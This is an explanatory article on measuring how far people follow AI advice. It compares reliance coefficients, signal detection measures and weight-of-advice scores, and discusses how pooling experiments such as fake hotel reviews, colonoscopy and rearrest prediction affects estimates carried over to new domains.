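# Estimating human reliance on AI advice from pooled experiments, and transferring the estimates across domains

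## What an AI-advice experiment records and how reliance becomes a number

AI systems now advise people on many decisions that people still make. For example, a model may mark a skin lesion as suspicious before a dermatologist decides whether to take a biopsy, or score a video as a probable fake before a moderator decides whether it stays online. Human reliance on AI advice is the extent to which the person's final decision follows the recommendation. Researchers measure it in experiments and usually summarize the results as a reliance coefficient, which is any number that represents how strongly people's final answers respond to AI advice.

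A hospital or platform that has a person review an AI system's output needs to know what share of the AI's errors the reviewer will let through. It could find out by running an experiment with its own staff and cases, but such experiments are slow and often need experts. Many other experiments already exist, on tumour slides, hotel reviews, deepfakes and rearrest predictions. An alternative is to estimate a coefficient once from their results and apply it to a new domain, meaning the subject matter and task in which people get advice. Whether this works depends first on what the coefficients measure, and coefficients with similar names often measure different things.

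These measures all concern behaviour. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) separates reliance, which is something a person does, from trust, which is a state of mind. For example, a clerk short of time may follow a system she distrusts. Most of the older experiments used classifiers, models that pick a label from a short list, so the advice was plainly right or wrong. As Ibrahim and colleagues point out, a language model's output can be partly right or a matter of opinion. Researchers then have to decide how to score the output before they can count following it as a mistake.

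### First answers, advice and final answers

In a two-stage design, the participant gives a first answer, sees the AI's advice and then gives a final answer. In a one-stage design, the advice appears with the question, and the experimenter records only a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty used the two-stage design and four used the one-stage design, with some using both.

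An experiment can detect reliance only when the advice is contrary, meaning that it differs from the person's first answer. If a doctor thinks a mole is benign and the AI agrees, the final answer "benign" doesn't show what influence the AI had. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, where 46 participants sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue with the help of a classifier, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) therefore do not count such trials as reliance of any kind. The problem is worse in a one-stage design, which records no first answer on any trial. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) argue in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that without a first answer, nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or would have made the same decision alone. The experimenter then needs a substitute for the first answer, usually from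 people or cases without advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), for example, each clinician worked through four patient vignettes and saw AI advice on three.

A weakness of two-stage designs is that people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. Fogliato and colleagues tested for this in 2021 with a statistical model that predicts rearrest. One group saw the prediction with the question, while another answered before seeing it and then revised. The groups' accuracy did not clearly differ. Guo, Wu and colleagues later found in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) that the best attainable scores did differ between the two groups, so similar accuracy need not mean similar use of the advice.

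The time between the two answers also varies. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, showed the advice within the same round of a forecasting game. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, waited two weeks before showing their pathology experts the same images again with AI help. Over two weeks, some estimates will drift at random, and drift towards the advice looks the same as reliance.

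The records form a hierarchy in which trials belong to participants, participants to studies, and studies to domains. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 experts assess 20 images each with AI help, which produced 560 assessments. These assessments are not independent, because an expert who dislikes software will resist it on all 20 images, and an image that the AI badly misjudges puts all 28 experts at risk of being misled. For predictions about a new domain, the number of studies and domains matters most, since even a study with a thousand participants covers only one task with one AI and one set of instructions.

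### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Raees and Papangelis found three versions of these definitions across 22 studies. Ten studies used the traditional version, which depends only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten used the version that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), in which a person over-relies by giving up a right answer for wrong advice and under-relies by keeping a wrong answer despite right advice. The remaining two used a "dominance" scheme, which has a separate label for each of the eight combinations of right or wrong first answer, advice and final answer.

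The versions differ on how to classify shared mistakes. If a participant takes a genuine hotel review for a fake, the AI also labels it fake, and the participant sticks with that answer, the traditional view classes this as over-reliance. Comparing the three schemes, Casolin and colleagues leave the same case unclassified under Schemmer's proposal, because the participant had made the mistake before seeing the AI's advice. A worked example will show how much this matters for a reviewer's error rate.

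### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment with 1,000 trials of a task with two possible answers, the person's first answer matches the AI's advice on 650 trials and differs from it on the other 350. We assume that nobody changes an answer that matches the advice.

| First answer and advice | Trials | Person adopts the advice | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 220 | 75 | 145 |
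| AI wrong, person right | 130 | 26 | 104 |

The adoption rates of 34% and 20% are realistic. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) estimated the same averages from ten pooled datasets. A researcher can compute at least seven coefficients from these few counts. In the formulas, H is the adoption rate for correct advice and F is the adoption rate for wrong advice. The term z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left.

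| Coefficient | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | final answers that match the advice ÷ all trials | 751/1,000 = 75.1% |
| Switch rate | adoptions ÷ trials with contrary advice | 101/350 = 28.9% |
| Correct-advice adoption rate (H) | adoptions of correct contrary advice ÷ trials with correct contrary advice | 75/220 = 34.1% |
| Wrong-advice adoption rate (F) | adoptions of incorrect contrary advice ÷ trials with incorrect contrary advice | 26/130 = 20.0% |
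| Logistic slope for correctness | ln[H/(1 − H)] − ln[F/(1 − F)] | 0.727 |
| Discrimination (d′) | z(H) − z(F) | 0.43 |
| Response bias (c) | −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] | 0.63 |

An agreement rate of 75% overstates reliance on the AI, because 65 of those 75 points come from answers that already matched before the AI gave any advice. People who ignored the AI would still score 65%, and they would score higher on an easier task, where person and AI are both usually right.

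The switch rate excludes coincidental agreement but still combines good advice with bad, so it changes with the AI's accuracy even if people respond to each kind of advice as before. If 300 of the 350 contrary recommendations had been correct, the same adoption rates for correct and incorrect advice would have produced a switch rate of about 32%.

The two adoption rates avoid this, and they are the most useful pair of numbers to take from an experiment. They also have other names in the literature. Schemmer's "relative AI reliance" is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches to the advice, so it equals H. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person keeps their answer, so in a two-answer task it equals 1 − F, here 80%. With three or more possible answers, relative self-reliance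 can differ from 1 − F, because the person and the AI can give different wrong answers. F counts such a trial, since the advice is incorrect and contradicts the first answer, but relative self-reliance excludes it because the first answer was wrong. Some authors combine the two measures. Campagner (2026) lists a summary that equals 1 if both are perfect and 0 otherwise, but hardly any real group of people could score 1.

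A logistic slope comes from a regression in which the log-odds of adopting contrary advice equal a constant plus a slope times an indicator for correct advice. With no other variables, the fitted slope is the difference in log-odds between the adoption rates for correct and wrong advice, which is ln(75/145) − ln(26/104) = 0.727. (Starting from the rounded 34% and 20% gives 0.72.) The odds of adoption are therefore about 2.07 times as high when the advice is right. The slope does not measure the overall level of adoption. People who accepted 90% of correct advice and 81% of wrong advice would have almost the same slope as the cautious people in the example, but they would be far more dangerous as reviewers of an unreliable AI.

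Anyone pooling published slopes also needs to check which effect each slope measures. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a coefficient of −0.092 (odds ratio 0.91) for trials with incorrect AI advice. This coefficient measures the effect of seeing an explanation. People who saw explanations overrode the incorrect advice in 37.7% of cases, compared with 40.0% for people who did not. Averaging this coefficient with slopes for the correctness of advice would be meaningless.

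In signal detection theory, the two adoption rates give separate measures of discrimination and response bias. Discrimination, d′, is how well people tell correct from incorrect advice; zero means they can't. Response bias, c, is their tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality, with positive values for reluctance. The people in the example discriminate a little (d′ = 0.43) and are quite reluctant to accept advice (c = 0.63). Small samples can produce rates of 0 or 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends the usual correction, adding one half to each count and one to each total before dividing.

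The same paper treats checking AI output as error detection, so a "hit" is an error that the checker corrects and a "false alarm" is a true statement that the checker needlessly changes. With these labels, d′ in the example stays at 0.43 but c becomes −0.63. Anyone pooling published values of c must therefore first check how each paper defines a hit. The paper also gives a formula for the best criterion, under which a checker should require more evidence before changing anything when errors are rarer or needless corrections have worse consequences. A value of c that is sensible in one domain can therefore be reckless in another.

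Answering the reviewer's question requires one more assumption, about the 650 trials on which the person and the AI initially agreed. If both were right on 550 and both wrong on 100, the AI makes 230 errors in all. The reviewer adopts 26 of the 130 errors that contradict a correct first answer and accepts all 100 that match the reviewer's own mistakes. The reviewer therefore accepts 126 of the 230 errors, or 55%, although the wrong-advice adoption rate is only 20%. In general, if s is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer would also have made alone, and F is the wrong-advice adoption rate, the reviewer accepts a share s + (1 − s) × F of the AI's errors. Reliance experiments provide F, but s depends on how much human and AI mistakes overlap in the new domain, which no reliance coefficient measures.

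### Numerical answers and the weight of advice

When the answer is a quantity, people can go part of the way. The weight of advice is the distance moved from the first answer towards the advice, divided by the whole distance between them:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Someone who first answers 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 45 has moved a quarter of the way to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. The weight is undefined when the advice equals the first answer and erratic when the two are close. If they differ by one unit, for example, a casual revision of three units gives a weight of 3 or −3. Researchers commonly drop trials with small gaps and clip the remaining weights to the range from 0 to 1.

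Some versions use absolute distances, which hides the direction of the revision. Campagner lists one that divides the size of the revision by the distance between the first estimate and the advice. A person who changes an estimate from 40 to 20 after receiving advice of 60 scores 1, the same as a person who adopts the advice in full. Rosbach and colleagues use a variant that divides the revision by the sum of the revision and the remaining distance to the advice. This score stays between 0 and 1, but the same change from 40 to 20 scores 0.33, as does a move one third of the way towards the advice. They acknowledge the ambiguity and add a regression that keeps the direction.

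### The choice of denominator

The pathology experiment shows how much a rate depends on its denominator. The 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, first alone and then with the output of a cell-detection model. Direct DNA sequencing requires 25% tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage.

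In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, an expert switched to the AI's answer. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake, and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7% (38 of 560), where automation bias means uncritically adopting what a machine suggests.

An expert can make this error only when the first estimate is right and the AI is wrong. The 560 assessments also include some where the AI was right and others where the expert's first estimate was wrong. The wrong-advice adoption rate would be 38 divided by the number of assessments where the error was possible. With 200 such assessments the rate would be 19%, and with 100 it would be 38%. In the worked example, dividing by all 1,000 trials would turn an adoption rate of 20% into 2.6%, since 26 trials ended in this error.

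The 7% is the rate at which the AI gives wrong advice multiplied by the rate at which experts follow that advice, so a more accurate AI would lower it without any change in the experts. A hospital would be badly misled if it read the figure as "our pathologists will accept 7% of the AI's errors". Rosbach and colleagues note that the 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, and they take this as a sign that automation bias is robust across clinical settings. If the earlier rates have the same kind of denominator, the match is weak evidence, because experts who differ widely in how often they follow wrong advice can produce the same figure when their AIs' error rates also differ.

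On the original percentage scale, a regression of the expert's final estimate on their first estimate and the AI's prediction gives weights of 0.55 and 0.44, respectively. The same 560 assessments therefore yield both "7%" and "nearly half", and both figures are correct. Whether the AI appears to help also depends on the scale. Across the 25% line, harmful switches outnumbered helpful ones by 38 to 29, but when the experts had no time limit, their average error was 11.7 percentage points with the AI and 13.6 without it.

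### The choice of estimator

Two researchers can also get different coefficients from the same formula and trials if they average differently. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people play city managers who forecast quantities such as the number of applications to a grant programme. In each round, participants made a forecast, received a recommendation and forecast again. The recommendations were labelled as coming from "enterprise AI" (a municipal decision-support system), "personal AI" (an outside assistant) or a human expert. The experimenters had fixed all the numbers in advance, so the results show how people react to a labelled source, not to a live language model. Each participant saw each source alone in two rounds, which gives 138 observations per source.

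| Source of the advice | Weight by pooled least squares | Average of people's ratios |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Even the order changes: enterprise AI comes first in one column and last in the other. The right-hand column is the simpler one. It takes the weight of advice in each round, averages within each person and then averages over people, so a round with a small gap counts as much as one with a large gap. Pooled least squares looks for the single weight w that minimises the sum of squared misfits,

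Σ [(final − first) − w × (advice − first)]²

and an appendix to the paper shows what this amounts to. Before any limits on its range, the solution is an average of the same round-by-round ratios, with each round weighted by the square of its gap. A round in which the advice lies 100 units away counts a hundred times as much as one in which it lies 10 units away.

Two invented rounds show the effect. In one, the gap is 10 and the person moves 1, a ratio of 0.1. In the other, the gap is 100 and the person moves 60, a ratio of 0.6. The plain average is 0.35, while least squares gives (100 × 0.1 + 10,000 × 0.6) ÷ 10,100, or 0.60. In the real data, pooled least squares is also far above the average ratio, so participants must have moved a larger fraction of the way in rounds where they started far from the advice. Erratic ratios from tiny gaps don't explain the difference, because the average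 for personal AI was 0.41 under each of several cut-offs for small gaps, with and without clipping.

Both estimates are valid. The average ratio describes a typical person in a typical round, while the pooled weight predicts large revisions better, which may matter more to someone worried about large errors. The pooled weight is also less stable, because a few distant first forecasts can dominate it. Adding five participants to the sample raises the weight for enterprise AI from 0.65 to 0.70. A researcher who took 0.55 from one study and 0.41 from another could mistake the gap for a difference between domains, but here both figures come from the same people in the same rounds.

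### The level of reliance and the ability to discriminate

Most of these coefficients measure how much people rely on AI advice but don't show whether they should rely on it more or less. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* argues that the literature often conflates how much people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are. Guo and colleagues separate the two most carefully, starting from two conflicting diagnoses. When people with AI help score below the AI alone, the natural diagnosis is that they should have followed it more. But when researchers sort the individual mistakes in such experiments, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less.

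They avoid this problem by defining reliance without judging whether it is good or bad. The reliance level is the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that it differs from the person's own, which is the same as the switch rate. They then compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI are to be right in each kind of case and always picks the answer more likely to be right. The comparison uses four scores, calculated here for the worked example with one point per correct answer and the same assumption that 550 of the 650 agreements are right.

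The rational baseline is 770 points, the better result of two blanket policies. Always following the AI earns 770, and always following the person earns 680. The rational benchmark is what an ideal decision-maker earns by judging each disagreement on its merits. It is 900 if something in every case reveals who is right. The 130-point difference is the most that combining human and AI could add. The participants switched to the AI's advice 101 times. An ideal decision-maker limited to 101 switches would switch only when the advice was correct and earn 550 + 130 + 101 = 781, the best possible score at that level of reliance. The participants earned 550 + 75 + 104 = 729, with 75 points from switching to correct advice and 104 from keeping their own correct answers.

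The shortfall from 900 to 729 has two parts. Reliance loss is (900 − 781) ÷ 130 = 0.92, and comes from switching 101 times when 220 switches were called for. Discrimination loss is (781 − 729) ÷ 130 = 0.40, and comes from making 26 of those switches to wrong advice. People in the example would gain more from following the AI more often than from choosing better when to follow it.

Guo and colleagues re-analysed a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Nearly all the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. Participants also followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but correcting this would have gained almost nothing. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, a classifier spotted fake hotel reviews so much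 better than the participants did that the benchmark was barely higher than the score for always following the classifier. Human judgement could add little, and Guo and colleagues conclude that the design was poorly suited to studying human-AI teamwork.

The weak point of the method is the benchmark. When every case is unique, as with texts, the data cannot show how often the AI would be right on cases just like a given one. Assuming that the ideal decision-maker could have foreseen each known outcome, as the 900 points above do, overstates what anyone could achieve, while grouping similar cases understates it. Guo and colleagues base their main results on the first approach and confirm them with the second. Both require the first answer, the advice, the final answer and the correct answer for every trial, which cannot be recovered from a published average.

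## Pooling trial records from experiments with a first answer

A published coefficient depends on the choice of denominator and averaging method. Someone with the trial records can apply one definition to every study. Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, had 21 endoscopists diagnose 504 filmed bowel lesions alone and then, at least two weeks later, with a classifier's advice. On lesions that the classifier got right, the advice multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48. That odds ratio does not determine an adoption rate, because the share of errors corrected also depends on initial accuracy. An endoscopist who was right about 80% of these lesions alone would reach 93% with advice, a net correction of two-thirds of the errors, while one who started at 60% would reach 84%, a net correction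 of three-fifths. With the records, an analyst can count how often endoscopists adopted contrary advice.

Berger and colleagues did this kind of counting for ten public datasets, which contain 41,809 choices by 1,229 people about 3,220 cases. They wanted to compare AI advice with a "hybrid confirmation tree", in which a person and an AI decide separately and, if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points in the pooled estimate. Their estimates of how people respond to advice are useful apart from this comparison.

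### The ten datasets

| Task and year | Adviser and its accuracy | First answer | Choices | People | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews, 2018 | Text classifier, 87% | Inferred | 1,600 | 80 | 319 |
| Sentiment of beer reviews, 2021 | Text classifier, 84% | Inferred | 4,650 | 92 | 50 |
| Sentiment of book reviews, 2021 | Text classifier, 84% | Inferred | 4,550 | 91 | 50 |
| Rearrest, 2021 | Logistic regression, 67% | Recorded | 5,753 | 271 | 1,983 |
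| Skin lesions to biopsy, 2021 | Image classifier, 83% | Recorded | 480 | 20 | 24 |
| Deepfake videos, 2022 | Video classifier, 78% | Recorded | 3,044 | 304 | 54 |
| Colonoscopy, experts, 2022 | Video classifier, 79% | Recorded | 5,040 | 10 | 504 |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts, 2022 | Video classifier, 79% | Recorded | 5,544 | 11 | 504 |
| Melanoma, 2024 | Image classifier, 80% | Recorded | 1,508 | 109 | 196 |
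| News headlines, 2024 | ChatGPT 3.5, 52% | Inferred | 9,640 | 241 | 40 |

The total of 3,220 cases includes the 504 colonoscopy videos only once because both colonoscopy groups watched the same ones. Nine of the ten advisers were statistical models that choose between labels. The tenth, used in the headlines experiment, was an old generative language model.

Six of the ten datasets, containing 51% of the choices, recorded first answers. For the other four, Berger and colleagues inferred adoption by comparing people who received advice with a control group that received none.

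The experiments that recorded a first answer differ in when they collected the second. In the deepfake, rearrest and biopsy experiments, people answered, saw the advice and revised at once. The melanoma experiment collected the two answers in separate phases, and the colonoscopy experiment left at least two weeks between them, long enough for some answers to change regardless of the advice. If one in ten of the answers that a doctor would otherwise have kept flipped by chance, true adoption rates of 34% and 20% would be measured as 41% and 28%, making the doctor appear less discriminating and more willing to take advice.

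Asking for a first answer may itself improve how people use advice. From the rearrest experiment, Berger and colleagues included only participants who made a prediction before seeing the algorithm's output. Guo and colleagues re-analysed that experiment and found that these participants' reliance was closer to the ideal level than that of participants who saw the output with the question. Rates from experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore overstate how well people use advice in workplaces where it is on the screen from the start.

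### How often people adopted the advice

People and AI disagreed in about a third of cases. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person wrong, and in 13% it was the other way round. When the contrary advice was correct, people adopted it 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time and adopted the wrong advice the other 20%. These rates, which the earlier worked example also used, give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63.

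The tie-breakers in the confirmation tree sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. Treating their votes as responses to advice gives a d′ of about 0.48 and a c of about −0.31. By this measure, the tie-breakers were scarcely better than the advised people at telling correct AI answers from incorrect ones, and nearly all of the difference is that they were more willing to side with the AI. Berger and colleagues emphasize poor discrimination more, though they also name low reliance as a cause. Going by their averages, though, low reliance seems to explain most of the tree's advantage.

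A d′ computed from average rates can be lower than the d′ in any of the studies. Suppose people in one study adopt 90% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice, while people in another adopt 30% and 10%. Each study has a d′ of 0.76, but the average rates are 60% and 40%, which give a d′ of 0.51. Averaging over studies with very different response biases understates how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice, so 0.43 is probably too low for a typical dataset in this pool.

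### From adoption rates to assisted accuracy

Berger and colleagues use the two adoption rates to calculate how accurate a person will be with advice. Let p be the person's accuracy alone and a the AI's accuracy, with H and F the adoption rates for correct and wrong advice, as before. In a task with two possible answers, there are three ways to finish with the right one:

assisted accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × a × H

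The table below applies this to a person who is right 70% of the time and an AI that is right 77% of the time, the average across the ten datasets.

| Route to a correct final answer | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right, and the person stays | 0.70 × 0.77 | 0.539 |
| Only the person is right, and rejects the advice | 0.70 × 0.23 × 0.80 | 0.129 |
| Only the AI is right, and the person adopts the advice | 0.30 × 0.77 × 0.34 | 0.079 |
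| Assisted accuracy | sum | 0.746 |

Advice raises this person's accuracy from 70% to 74.6%, still below the AI's own 77%. When both are wrong, the person keeps a wrong answer, so that case adds nothing to their accuracy.

The formula assumes that nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares, and that the person's mistakes are independent of the AI's. The second assumption is false in these data. It implies that the person and the AI disagree in 39% of cases, but they disagreed in only 33%, because people and AI tend to fail on the same cases. This has little effect on the estimated gain from advice, which is (1 − p) × a × H minus p × (1 − a) × F, because overlapping mistakes shrink both terms. Replacing (1 − p) × a with the observed 21% and p × (1 − a) with the observed 13% gives a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 4.6 in the table.

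The formula does less well on a more direct check. Berger and colleagues also estimated accuracy with and without advice, separately for cases that the AI got right and wrong. Their figures imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the net gain is about 3 points, a third less than the formula predicts. One possible reason is that the product of averages differs from the average of products when datasets vary this much. Another is that the adoption rates for four of the datasets are inferred.

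By the same formula, assisted accuracy exceeds p only if H ÷ F is greater than the person's odds of being right alone divided by the AI's odds of being right. The pooled H ÷ F is 1.7, so with a 77% accurate AI, a person who is 85% accurate alone would break even. A more accurate person with the same adoption rates would lose more from wrong advice than they gained from correct advice.

### Differences between the datasets

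Berger and colleagues found "stark differences" between the datasets in both d′ and c, so the pooled averages may not be enough for a new domain. For the person in the table, keeping d′ at 0.43 but moving c from 0.63 to zero, so that the person is neither reluctant nor eager, raises assisted accuracy from 74.6% to 76.8%. Doubling d′ instead and leaving c at 0.63 raises it to 77.4%.

Telling people to trust the AI more would help in the hotel-review task but not in the book-review task. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, barely better than chance, while the classifier was right 87% of the time. They were poor at telling its good advice from its bad and took too little of it. According to Berger and colleagues, accepting more advice would have made them at least as accurate as the confirmation tree. In the book-review task, people were right 88% of the time and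 the classifier 84%. Response bias was already close to neutral, and only a much better ability to tell good advice from bad could have brought advised people up to the tree's accuracy.

The hotel-review experiment also shows that one dataset can yield different reliance coefficients. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) showed some participants only the classifier's label and others the label with a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate. Participants' accuracy rose from 51% to about 62% with the label alone and to about 75% with the accuracy statement, relative gains of about 21% and 46%. The pooled adoption rates predict 64% for this task, which is close to the label-only result (though this dataset contributed to the averages) and far below the result with the accuracy statement. Berger and colleagues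 classified the group who saw the statement as one of their "explainable AI" conditions, so it isn't included in the ten-dataset averages. Using that group to represent the hotel-review task would have produced a much higher estimate of reliance from the same reviews and classifier.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, too, the interface changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them distinguish correct from flawed advice. Appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% of trials with a single overall recommendation to 66.9% with explanations and a breakdown of the advice. Berger and colleagues found no clear pattern in d′ or c when they compared explained with unexplained advice, or high with low performers. An analyst therefore can't correct the pooled values for a new domain just by knowing how skilled its users are.

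Berger and colleagues report that their signal detection model correctly predicted whether the tree or the advised person would be more accurate in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is limited support for the model, because the tree was less accurate in only a handful of the comparisons, and always predicting that it would be more accurate would have been right about as often. The model's accuracies and adoption rates also came from the same datasets whose results it predicted. The result therefore shows that the formula summarises these experiments adequately, but it does not test whether coefficients from nine datasets predict the tenth.

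### The weight of each study

Any pooled average depends on what counts as one unit of evidence. The ten datasets differ so much in shape that the choice of unit changes which dataset dominates the average.

| Dataset | Share of choices | Share of people | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 23% | 20% | 1% |
| Colonoscopy, both groups | 25% | 2% | 16% |
| Rearrest | 14% | 22% | 62% |
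| Deepfake videos | 7% | 25% | 2% |
| Skin lesions to biopsy | 1% | 2% | 1% |

With equal weights, each dataset would count for 10%, including the biopsy dataset with its 480 choices. The weighting also affects the AI's average accuracy, which is 77% if each dataset counts equally and 72.5% if each choice does, because the largest dataset has the least accurate adviser.

That adviser's 52% accuracy depends partly on how its answers were coded. ChatGPT 3.5 identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% of them false. Berger and colleagues followed the original experimenters in scoring "unsure" as incorrect. Under this rule, 19 of the 40 headlines came with wrong advice, and for at least 13 of those 19 the model's answer was "unsure". A participant who still believed a true headline after seeing "unsure" would count as having resisted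 wrong advice. If every choice counts equally, this rule affects almost a quarter of the pool.

Weighting by trial estimates the average recorded choice, which is rarely of interest because the number of choices in a dataset depends on budgets and how long participants were willing to continue. Weighting by study estimates the average across studies, but it gives a small, noisy experiment as much influence as a large one. The usual compromise is to weight by precision. *Meta‐analysis using individual participant data* (Burke, Ensor and Riley, 2016) describes the two standard versions. If every study estimates the same true value, each study's weight is 1 ÷ v, where v is the square of its standard error. If true values vary between studies with variance τ², the weight is 1 ÷ (v + τ²).

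Two invented studies illustrate how far apart the results can be. The first has 9,640 choices, an adoption rate of 20% and a standard error of 2 percentage points. The second has 480 choices, an adoption rate of 60% and a standard error of 6 percentage points.

| Weighting | Pooled adoption rate |
|---|---|
| By trial | 22% |
| By precision, one true rate | 24% |
| By precision, true rates vary | 40% |
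| By study | 40% |

In the third row, τ is 28 points, the value a standard estimator gives for two results so far apart. When the variation between studies is much larger than the error within them, extra trials in one study hardly affect its weight, and precision weighting treats the studies almost equally. Variation between reliance experiments is probably often this large. An average over so few studies is also very uncertain.

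Precision weighting requires an accurate standard error, which depends on the number of people and cases as well as trials. In the forecasting game of Liu and Sinchaisri, which had 69 players, the 95% confidence interval for the pooled weight on enterprise AI runs from 0.42 to 0.79. The number of cases can limit precision even more. In the biopsy dataset, the classifier is right on about 83% of 24 skin lesions, so the adoption rate for wrong advice is based on only four images, and one misleading image could change it a good deal.

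### One joint model or one estimate per study

Pooling trials from several studies without accounting for which study each came from can make participants appear to discriminate between correct and wrong advice when they don't. Suppose study A has 100 contrary trials, 80 of them with correct advice, and its participants adopt 60% of the advice whether it is correct or wrong. Study B also has 100 contrary trials, but only 20 with correct advice, and its participants adopt 20% of both kinds. Neither study shows discrimination, but the pooled data show adoption of 52% for correct advice and 28% for wrong advice, a d′ of 0.63, because most of the correct advice went to participants in study A, who were more willing to adopt any advice.

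One sound alternative is to estimate the coefficient within each study and then average the estimates. Another is to fit one joint model that keeps track of which trials belong to which study. Statisticians call these two-stage and one-stage meta-analysis, respectively, but the terms are unrelated to two-stage and one-stage experiments. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Two-stage or not two-stage?* that the two approaches closely agree if they use the same assumptions and estimation method, unless the data are sparse.

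Their main example comes from 25 trials of vitamin D against respiratory infections. The joint model gave an odds ratio of 0.88, while study-by-study estimation gave 0.80. The results differed because the two analyses estimated the variance between trials differently and so weighted the trials differently. Both gave 0.88 when that variance was set to zero. In seven trials with very few events, by contrast, the joint model gave 1.91 and study-by-study estimation gave 1.31. Riley and colleagues recommend the joint model when most studies have fewer than about 20 to 30 participants per group or fewer than about ten events. The biopsy dataset is near that limit. Its 20 dermatologists made about 80 choices with wrong advice, and at the pooled rate of 20% they would have switched from right to wrong only about ten times.

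An analyst who fits a joint model must still decide what may vary between studies. With a fixed effect, all studies share one true coefficient, which the pooled number estimates. With varying effects, each study has its own coefficient, drawn from a distribution, and the pooled number estimates the average of that distribution. The analyst must make the same choice for the intercept, which in a model of adoption is the baseline willingness to take advice. Burke and colleagues generally prefer a separate intercept for each trial, since medical researchers mainly want the difference between treatment and control. They allow that drawing the intercepts from a distribution makes more sense when the average baseline is itself of interest. That applies here, because a model with ten separate intercepts can't predict the baseline in an eleventh domain.

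Berger and colleagues' model, which produced the 34% and 80%, lets the intercept vary between datasets and between cases but estimates a single effect of the AI's correctness. The outcome is whether the final answer was right, so in a dataset with a higher intercept, people adopt correct advice and reject wrong advice more often. The model therefore lets datasets differ in discrimination but assumes they share the same overall willingness to accept advice. The separate estimates of c contradict this assumption. The 34% and 80% are still reasonable averages, but a model meant for new domains would need to let both adoption rates vary.

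### Whether people respond and how far they move

Adoption rates treat a response to advice as all or nothing. When people answer on a scale, a pooled average combines how many people respond to the advice with how far they move towards it. The average weight of advice is 0.3 if half of the participants ignore the advice and the rest move 60% of the way, but also if 70% ignore it and 30% adopt it in full. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, proposed an "activation-integration" model to separate the two. In this model, a person first responds to the advice or ignores it (activation), and those who respond then decide how far to move (integration).

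More than 1,100 online workers judged the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a Reddit post was sarcastic, or whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. Each task had 32 questions, and participants answered on a slider between two labels. After their first answer, they saw advice marked with a computer icon or a person icon. The advice was the same under both icons. It was the average answer of about 50 earlier participants, with some random shifts, and no AI had produced it. The experimenters counted people as activated if they moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length, even if they only became more or less confident in the same answer. Activation rates therefore measure something different from adoption rates, and the two can't validly be pooled.

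| Task | Participants on average expected better performance from | Activated by "human" advice | Activated by "AI" advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art period | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| City | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Sarcasm | People | 39.8% | 34.0% |

The label changed how many people responded, and the direction matched what participants believed about the task. Among those who responded, the distribution of movements did not differ significantly between the two labels in any task. Similarly, in a regression over all four tasks, a one-standard-deviation stronger belief in the adviser raised the odds of activation by about 28% but had no detectable effect on how far people then moved. One standard deviation of extra confidence in the first answer had a larger effect, cutting the odds of activation by about 44% and also reducing the movement that followed.

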